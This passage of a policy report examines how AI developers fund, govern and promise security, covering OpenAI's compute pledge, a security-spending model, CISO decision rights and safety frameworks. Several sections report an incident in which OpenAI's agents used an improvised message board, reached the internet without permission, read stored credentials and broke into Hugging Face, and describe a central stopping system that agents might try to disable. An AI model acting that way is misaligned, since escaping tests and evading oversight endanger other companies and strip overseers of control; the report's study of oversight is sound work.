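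OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1 or 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

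In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five US senators asked whether the company planned to honour its pledge. OpenAI replied that it would continue to do so, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. It added that it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team, but it did not say how much that work had used. Chief executive Sam Altman also said the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

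OpenAI has a point that the computing power was not meant for one team alone. Its 2023 announcement dedicated the 20 percent to the problem of aligning superintelligent systems, and said that it expected many teams to contribute. Its case for counting all safety work is weaker, because that problem is narrower and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet much of the target with tests that it would have run anyway.

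The timetable was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of it in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that it broke its promise.

The reported 1 or 2 percent also doesn't prove much unless we know which total it refers to. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, it promised 20 units over the four years. If it later grew to 1,000 units, it could supply all 20 in a single year and use only 2 percent of that year's capacity. Kahn's sources are more useful because they compared the team's share with the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

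It seems very likely that the team got fewer resources than it needed. The six anonymous sources were on the losing side of a budget dispute and could be wrong or unfair, but Leike supported their main complaint under his own name. Without the company's records, it is impossible to judge whether the company as a whole kept its promise, and the promise is worded so loosely that even the records might not be enough.

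A company that promises 10 percent of its computing power for security should therefore say which total it means, by when, on what chips and for which work. It should also protect the allocation from staff changes. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to get chips for the team, and he never returned to work after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after that fight, though one said it had existed from the beginning.

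### How much is security worth to the company?

These figures don't establish how much a company ought to spend. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model that partly answers that question for a firm that wants to maximise its own expected gain.

Suppose that a firm faces a probability v of a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and that the breach would cost it L. Its expected loss is v × L. If it spends an amount z, the probability falls to S(z). The firm's expected gain from the spending is:

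(v − S(z)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by just one dollar. For two broad families of the function S, they proved that this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect without the extra spending.

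One of those families shows why there is a ceiling. Let S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x)/x, where x = k × v × L. If k is very small, security hardly works and the firm should spend nothing. If k is very large, a little money removes most of the risk. The share is highest between these extremes, at x = e, where it equals 1/e.

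A developer with a 20 percent chance of a theft that would cost it $10 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should spend at most about $0.74 billion on security. If k has the value that makes this ceiling apply, spending that much cuts the chance of theft to about 7.4 percent. This reduces the expected loss by about $1.26 billion, for a net gain of roughly half a billion dollars.

If the same theft would cost society $100 billion, including the developer's own $10 billion, the expected loss to society is $20 billion and the ceiling rises to about $7.4 billion. The best amount of spending for society can be well below that ceiling. With the same value of k, it is about $2.4 billion, which would cut the chance of theft to about 0.7 percent.

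The developer has no financial reason to raise its spending from $0.74 billion to $2.4 billion. The additional $1.7 billion or so would reduce society's expected loss by about $6.6 billion, but only about $0.66 billion of that reduction would go to the developer. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little even if it calculates them perfectly, and competition may reduce its spending further.

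The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes also believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, so they used rewards and penalties to change firms' security incentives.

Gordon and Loeb's model is more useful for judging whether a developer spends too much or too little on security than for setting its budget. It assumes that security improves smoothly with spending, but a half-shielded building may not stop any attackers. The model's 37 percent ceiling does not apply to such all-or-nothing projects, and the highest security levels include several of them. If a single $1.9 billion project would remove the developer's whole risk in the example, the developer should pay for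 it, even though it costs 95 percent of the expected loss.

The model also treats the risk from an attacker as fixed, but an intelligence service that fails once can try harder or bribe someone. Nobody knows the real numbers, either. A developer can estimate lost sales, but not what it would cost the world if a hostile state had its best AI model two years early. Even with good estimates, the model treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. A government might reasonably pay much more than $1 billion to avoid that risk.

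### What security costs in speed

Money may not be the main obstacle for companies that can raise billions. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, which could slow model development. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such tight competition, AsiaOne reported.

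The slowdown comes largely from small interruptions. A researcher looking for a fault in a training program might make 20 minor changes in a day. If each change has to wait 15 minutes for approval, the researcher loses five hours. On an isolated network, the same researcher can't download a missing piece of software or let an outside engineer log in to repair a machine. Someone has to check whatever is needed and bring it in.

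Restricting information slows research in a less visible way. Researchers who don't know about a colleague's project may repeat it, or spend weeks on a problem the colleague has already solved. Nobody notices when a useful conversation doesn't happen, so it would be easy for a company to underestimate the delay and for researchers who dislike the rules to exaggerate it.

The effect on the whole company depends on how many people the restrictions affect. If a tenth of the researchers need direct access to the weights and the rules take 30 percent of their time, the company loses 3 percent of its research time. It loses more if everyone else has to wait for that tenth, and less if better tools let those researchers work without direct access. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to provide "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". A company that says security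 would slow it down too much should be able to say how many of its researchers need that access.

### Would starting early make it cheaper?

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic argued that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The argument is strong for slow work such as the secure buildings and specially designed chips of SL5. A company that starts in time loses no research speed, because its researchers can keep working during construction. A company that starts late may spend about the same on construction but lose far more time.

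Tools are also easier to change early. A company with 50 researchers can fairly quickly replace the software that gives them full access to the weights. Once 1,000 researchers rely on that software every day, the company has to rewrite far more code and retrain far more people.

But a two-person rule is just as annoying when adopted early, and the company has to live with it for longer. Some early purchases will also turn out to be mistakes because chips and attacks change, and a company that has spent its money on the wrong equipment may be worse off than one that waited.

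A company can avoid some of this by reserving the site, ordering suitable chips and rewriting its tools now, but putting the strictest access limits into force only when a model needs them. The SL5 Task Force similarly asks that companies be able to switch within six months. Waiting works better for weights than for algorithmic insights. Nobody can steal the weights of next year's model yet because they don't exist, but a thief can copy this year's research methods today and use them for years. Limiting who can read research code and documents is therefore worth some lost speed now.

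Early spending is also the easiest to postpone, because researchers complain immediately about measures that won't bring a benefit for years. Anthropic acknowledges that the work on its roadmap can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and says it hopes publishing the goals will help get the work done.

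## Who can stop a training run or a release on security grounds?

When a security measure would delay a release, someone at the company has to decide which comes first. Many safety frameworks say the company will stop in such a case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a model gains capabilities before the protections for them are in place. But someone has to give the order to stop, and that person may also have promised the release date. A promise to put security first therefore depends on decision rights, meaning recognised authority to make, block or escalate a particular decision.

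### From advice to veto

A company can give its security staff four different amounts of power over a test, a training run or a release.

The weakest power a commitment can give the chief information security officer (CISO), or another responsible officer, is a right to be consulted. Managers must ask for the officer's opinion but can go ahead regardless. This delays the project very little, but if managers ignore a warning that proves right, the resulting theft or escape can harm other people. Managers can easily ignore the officer's advice because they can still truthfully say that they consulted the officer.

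A right to escalate lets the officer take the disagreement to the board of directors. Work normally continues while the directors consider it, so the project still loses little time, but the officer has to bypass their boss and may suffer for it later. A board that meets every few months may not discuss a dangerous test until after it has finished. The directors also get most of their information from the executives who want to proceed.

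If the officer has a right to block until overruled in writing, work stops by default when the officer objects and restarts only when a named executive signs a statement accepting the risk. The objection delays the project, though perhaps only for as long as it takes to write the statement, and the executive takes responsibility for what follows. The right to block becomes useless if executives get used to signing.

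If the officer has a veto, nobody in management can restart work the officer has stopped. The company bears the full cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival. The officer is blamed for late releases but gets little credit for preventing thefts. That might make an officer too timid to use the veto, while an officer who fears blame for a breach might use it too often. Managers who dislike the officer's decisions can keep work out of the officer's review or appoint someone more agreeable.

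### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried about how the company was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the emails, made the exchange public in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said that the company added no security measures in response, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the story by 杨 (2026).

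OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that it had slowed some development and knew it had to improve faster. But some outside researchers said OpenAI had at first dismissed them when they reported security flaws.

The emails are good evidence that the employees gave the warning and the executives gave that answer. We have only the employees' word that nothing changed afterwards, but OpenAI's own account supports the substance of their complaint. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

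Some of the complaints to OpenAI's leaders and board about its shared code and research documents had been made years earlier. AsiaOne reported that the employees who complained argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information with relative ease. Asked about their view that management hadn't acted, Elana Widmann, another OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". That may fairly describe 2026, but it doesn't explain why employees who complained before the end of 2022 had to wait so long for action.

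Two ignored emails don't prove that OpenAI's executives ignored warnings in general, because any large company gets many warnings and journalists mostly hear about the ones that came before a disaster. The complaints from two groups of employees are stronger evidence, because they were about different problems, yet both groups concluded that the company had put competition or release dates first.

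OpenAI had further chances to act. About a month before 27 June, an internal team noticed one agent using an improvised message board and others accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) takes these details from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in which OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

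### Would more power have changed the outcome?

The two employees got a hearing and an answer, so they already had something close to a right to be consulted. A right to go to the board might not have achieved much more, since the complaints about code and documents had reached the board and the people who made them were still dissatisfied. Directors might have found a warning about particular tests easier to act on than a general complaint, but only if they had received it before the tests ended.

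A right to block until overruled would have had a better chance of getting the monitoring fixed. A written reply alone would have changed little, because the executives had already answered by email. A block would also have stopped the tests until an executive signed a statement that the models could run with poor monitoring. Someone determined to meet a release date might still have signed. But the executive might also have asked how long the fix would take, and found it easier than defending the signature later.

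A veto would have stopped the tests only if its holder agreed with the two employees. According to Yang, OpenAI staff said that president Greg Brockman and CISO Dane Stuckey made many of the company's day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If Stuckey had held a veto but thought the schedule more important than the monitoring, the tests would still have gone ahead.

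The failure on 27 June was different. The on-call staff looked at a genuine alert and judged that the evaluation could continue, so extra authority would not have helped them. They needed a rule about which way to err when they weren't sure.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most serious alerts. When its monitoring finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the on-call staff apparently let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have applied only if the system had put the alert in the most serious class. In that case, OpenAI would have expected the staff to pause the evaluation, because the agents really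 were moving through the network and the staff couldn't have shown that the alert was false.

Immediately after the July incident, the company also paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and then reviewed them one by one. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to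 meet its safety standards.

These pauses were expensive and are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop, but weaker evidence that security staff could make them stop, because the leaders had already seen their agents break into another company and state attorneys general were asking OpenAI to preserve its documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes two outsiders on the August pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

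In November, OpenAI described its new procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before public release. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out so that the company can find weaknesses first.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects to every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. Otherwise, an agent might keep itself running by disabling the system. Sabin reported that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

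The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so it also matters who can decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety framework it updated in April 2025, describes authority over releases most clearly. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The group's advice can range from approving a release to asking for stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

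| Decision | Who can make it, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Pause an activity after a top-priority alert | The safety, security and research teams, unless they can show that it was a false alarm |
| Pause a research model that reaches the internet | Nobody has to, because the system does it automatically and alerts security staff |
| Approve a release | The company's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
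| Delay a launch that leadership wants | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Settle a dispute over whether to disclose an incident | The Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI's safety and security staff thus have the most power over the smallest decisions. They can interrupt a suspicious job within minutes, but can only advise on whether to release a model. The two employees who sent the emails wanted better monitoring for a whole series of tests, which is a bigger decision than how to handle one alert but comes well before a release.

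In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company should require structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. An employee who thought the monitoring inadequate could then point to a gap in the required document. For now, the company calls full safety cases, which are rigorous, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases.

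Who holds which power may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. The new version would be a natural place to say whether the CISO can refuse to let a test begin and who could overrule the refusal.

### Whom should the security chief answer to?

A CISO who reports to the head of engineering or infrastructure has to persuade that executive to delay their own work, and the same executive controls the CISO's budget and pay. Reporting to the chief executive removes one layer of management and gives the CISO more standing in disputes with other executives, but chief executives care about release dates too. The reporting line matters less if the CISO can also speak to the board without management present.

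New York's financial regulator already requires the CISOs of the companies it supervises to report in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year. An annual report would have been too slow for OpenAI's tests, but the rule also requires timely reports about serious problems. The disclosed powers of OpenAI's CISO are more modest. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* names the CISO as one of several leaders who can propose updates to that framework.

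A board committee can overrule the chief executive, which no CISO can do, but it sees little of what happens. OpenAI's committee can delay launches, but the July incident happened during an evaluation, so there was no launch to delay. A committee with authority over security also needs power over dangerous tests, and a member or adviser whom staff can reach within hours.

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. Teams manage the risks of their own work. A separate risk function sets the rules and challenges those teams. Internal auditors check both and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) and argued that it could help them find and close gaps in their coverage of risks.

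OpenAI's incomplete monitoring was such a gap. An auditor could have compared the list of all runs in which models used tools with the list of runs the company monitored. The missing entries would have shown the directors that the two employees had a valid concern, without anyone having to decide whether they were too anxious. Internal audit is slow, though, and may examine a given system only once a year, so it is better for checking whether the company applies its rules than for stopping a test at short notice.

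The separate risk function could act faster, but its independence can be superficial. If engineering pays for it and its members hope to move into engineering jobs, they may be reluctant to challenge engineers. Reviewers from outside the team may also worry about the wrong things, because the people who understand a new model best are usually building it.

### Anthropic's officer, trust and founders

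Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the chief executive and this officer decided together whether the company's safeguards were good enough to proceed with training or release, so each had a veto, at least on paper. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first, but they didn't need approval from either. The current version of the policy still has a designated staff member who oversees its resources.

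In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can resist other executives in a way the two OpenAI employees could not. But as chief science officer, Kaplan was also responsible for research that a halt would delay.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), which described the company's filing to sell shares to the public. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

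Under this arrangement, public shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model early or to improve its security. The founders have great freedom to accept delay, but outsiders have to trust them to do so.

The trust could be an important check on a chief executive who repeatedly overruled security staff, because it could elect directors who would object. It could do little about a single risky test, which would be over before new directors joined the board. Dividing power also does not help with a fault that nobody has noticed. For example, an officer with a veto would have had no reason to stop the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic's models escaped from unless somebody had first noticed the open internet connection.

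### What protects someone who objects?

The authority to stop a training run or a release belongs to a few senior people, who often depend on more junior staff to tell them about problems. Those staff need a way to report that doesn't go through the manager they are complaining about, and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for reporting.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally in September 2026. Employees can also nominate incidents for public disclosure. Disagreements about disclosure go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The group may decide fairly, but an employee who suspects the leadership of hiding something has little reason to expect a fair decision.

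People who have left a company can speak more freely, unless they have agreed not to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released former employees from it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Even with such a promise, confidentiality rules usually still apply, and almost any specific statement about a company's security will draw on confidential information.

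California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report problems to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. In effect, the law gives these employees a limited right to escalate to the board.

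The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law in question, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An email saying that a test is poorly monitored might not qualify. A report about a leak of research secrets might not either, because the harm would be so indirect.

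A precise public promise can widen the protection, because the law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework said that the company monitors every test in which a model uses tools, an employee who found an unmonitored test would have evidence of a violation. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, the employee would have much less to report.

The law mostly helps employees after they have been punished. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. That standard is hard for an employer to meet, but a lawsuit may take years, and a researcher who wins will have spent those years away from the models in question.

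### The three dismissals

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust". According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

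The researchers described the events differently. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

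Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers whose job includes talking to outsiders could break a rule about what they may share, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. OpenAI has a security interest here, because a company can't protect itself against insiders if each employee decides which secrets to pass on. But it has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

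California's law would probably not settle the matter, because METR is a private organisation and a disclosure to it is not a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Sharing information with an independent evaluator may be one of the most useful things a safety researcher can do, yet the law doesn't clearly protect it. A company could address this gap by listing in writing what staff may share with each evaluator, and by appointing someone who must answer questions about doubtful cases within a day or two. Staff would then know what they could share, and the company could more easily show that it had dismissed someone for a genuine leak.

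A chief information security officer with a veto over tests isn't independent if the chief executive can dismiss them at will. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board has a say in appointing and removing the head of internal audit. An AI company could apply the same rule to anyone who can stop a training run or a release on security grounds.

### Would a veto stop too much?

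The main argument against strong security powers is that the people who hold them will use them too often, because an officer who wrongly allows a test may be responsible for a disaster, while one who wrongly blocks it only annoys some colleagues. If the officer becomes too cautious, colleagues will look for workarounds, and the company may end up slower and no safer.

How cautious an officer should be depends on how long the work would stop. Suppose that a block lasts t days and that each day of delay costs c. If the block has a probability p of preventing an incident that would cost L, it is worth having when:

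p × L > c × t

Suppose an incident would cost $1 billion and each day of delay costs $10 million. A three-day block costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 3 percent chance of preventing the incident. A 60-day block costs $600 million and needs more than a 60 percent chance. So an officer can reasonably stop work for three days on a suspicion, but should have strong evidence before stopping it for two months.

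Short blocks can be worth their cost even if most of them turn out to be unnecessary. With the same figures, 20 three-day blocks in a year would cost $600 million. If 19 were false alarms and one prevented an incident, the company and the public together would still be $400 million better off. Delay may cost more than this in a close race, where losing a few weeks could let a rival take the market.

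As with security budgets, an executive who counts only the company's own losses will reach a different answer. If the company would bear $200 million of the damage, the three-day block is worthwhile to the company only above a 15 percent chance. Even a careful executive would therefore overrule some blocks that protect the public, which is one reason to send difficult cases to someone who doesn't have to meet the release date.

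A time limit on a stop would prevent the longest and most expensive mistakes, but when it runs out, the decision should pass to someone else. If work restarted automatically, executives could wait out the stop. For example, a CISO could stop a test for 72 hours, during which an executive could sign an override. If nobody did, the test would stay stopped until a board committee ruled on it. Toner has argued that a pause should last long enough for the company to meet a safety standard, not for a fixed period. The committee could apply her idea by stating what the company must fix before the test resumes.

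Requiring executives to put overrides in writing would make them think about what they were accepting. After the Hugging Face incident, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena. An investigator like that would look for a signed statement that a test could run without proper monitoring. Executives might be tempted to avoid putting anything in writing, but that wouldn't help them if work couldn't restart without a signature.

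An appeal to the board takes longer, and directors may not understand the technical dispute. It makes most sense when a delay would be long or when an officer believes an override was reckless. That officer needs to reach the committee before the test starts, because afterward the committee can only assign blame.

Managers could still bypass the officer by describing a dangerous test as routine, or by running it on machines that the officer doesn't monitor. A system like Control Room could make this harder. If every research job has to connect to a central system before it can produce output, the company can also make that system block jobs that lack security approval. Anyone trying to bypass the officer would then have to tamper with the system, which is easier to detect than a missing approval form. This wouldn't stop an executive who can order the system's operators to let a job through,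 unless the operators also need the officer's consent.

Early reviews also reduce the conflict. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends managing risks before the final training run to minimize the burden. OpenAI's case supports this. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the models it monitors, a considerable amount. But if it had introduced some of that monitoring when the two employees wrote their emails, it might have avoided weeks of stopped research.

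A true veto is easiest to justify for actions that nobody can undo, such as moving model weights to a less secure site or connecting a dangerous test to the internet. For most other decisions, a block that executives can overrule in writing seems enough, provided they don't always overrule it. A company could publish how many times a year its security officer blocked work and how many times executives overruled those blocks. If executives overruled all 30 blocks in a year, the officer would in practice have little more than a right to be consulted.

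## What have developers promised, and have they kept it?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed the next year. One commitment was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by investing in cybersecurity, running a programme to detect insider threats, and giving access to the weights only to people who needed it for their work.

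The companies promised to put effort into security but not to achieve a particular level of it, so a company could do everything it promised and still have its weights stolen. Because the commitment didn't specify how much to spend or which attackers to defend against, a company that did very little could also claim to have kept it.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Read literally, the first seven companies promised nothing about the weights of the models they were selling at the time, but the commitments would cover any stronger models they built. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into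 force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

### Scoring the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording of the eight commitments. Three were about the security of model weights: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

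The companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. On model weight security the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI.

The 16 companies could have earned 48 points for weight security across three indicators. They earned 17 percent, or about eight points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These five could have earned 15, so even the companies that disclosed something showed only about half of what they had promised.

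A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found weak security. The companies promised to publish what they had done only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to explain how it catches disloyal staff. Some of the 11 companies also train few models of their own, so Wang and colleagues thought the security commitment didn't suit them well.

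Still, secrecy is a weak reason to disclose nothing. A company can confirm that it has an insider threat programme without helping anyone evade it. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway. Without such a report, outsiders can't distinguish a company that carefully protects its weights from one that neglected its commitment after signing it.

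### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. On security they largely repeated the White House wording, promising to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The bigger change was that each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

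The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version, and the dates cluster around the summit. Meta, the Emirati company G42, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs between 3 and 9 February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on 10 February, and Cohere published its framework the next day. Twelve companies have now published a framework, but some signatories still have not.

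It's easy to check whether a company has published a document by a certain date, but the Seoul commitments let each company decide what thresholds and protections to include in it, and these vary a lot.

### Which capabilities trigger which protection?

The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's current policy. DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.

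| Company | Trigger | Security response | Attackers it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks | Roughly RAND's SL2 | Opportunistic professional hackers |
| Google DeepMind | A model substantially accelerates AI research | Roughly SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| Google DeepMind | A model could fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | Leading states' standard operations |
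| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard | No class named |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability in the same areas | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough controls | No class named |
| Anthropic | A highly capable model, while Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | No class fixed in advance |

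Google DeepMind's security levels are the easiest to check because RAND has published what each one requires. But the company presents them as the minimum that the whole field should adopt, which is weaker than promising to reach them itself. It recommends only SL2 for models that help people make biological weapons. That is surprisingly low because SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders, so a well-organised gang could steal such a model even if Google DeepMind followed its own recommendation. The company recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research, presumably because a thief could use one to build others.

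OpenAI lists types of control, such as access management and independent security audits, without saying which attackers they should stop. OpenAI has treated some models as "High" in biology since July 2025, so its "High" standard should already be in force. An outsider could ask whether the company has each control, but would have no agreed way to decide whether the controls are good enough. Two companies could both satisfy a list like this even if only one could stop a criminal syndicate.

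All three companies have kept some flexibility in case a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider competitors' models in its deployment decisions.

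A rival's careless release is a reason to relax security only if the rival has also lost control of its weights. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, stealing another one adds little to the danger. That isn't true if the rival offers its model only through its own service, where it can still control how people use it.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could promise much more by using practices that already exist.

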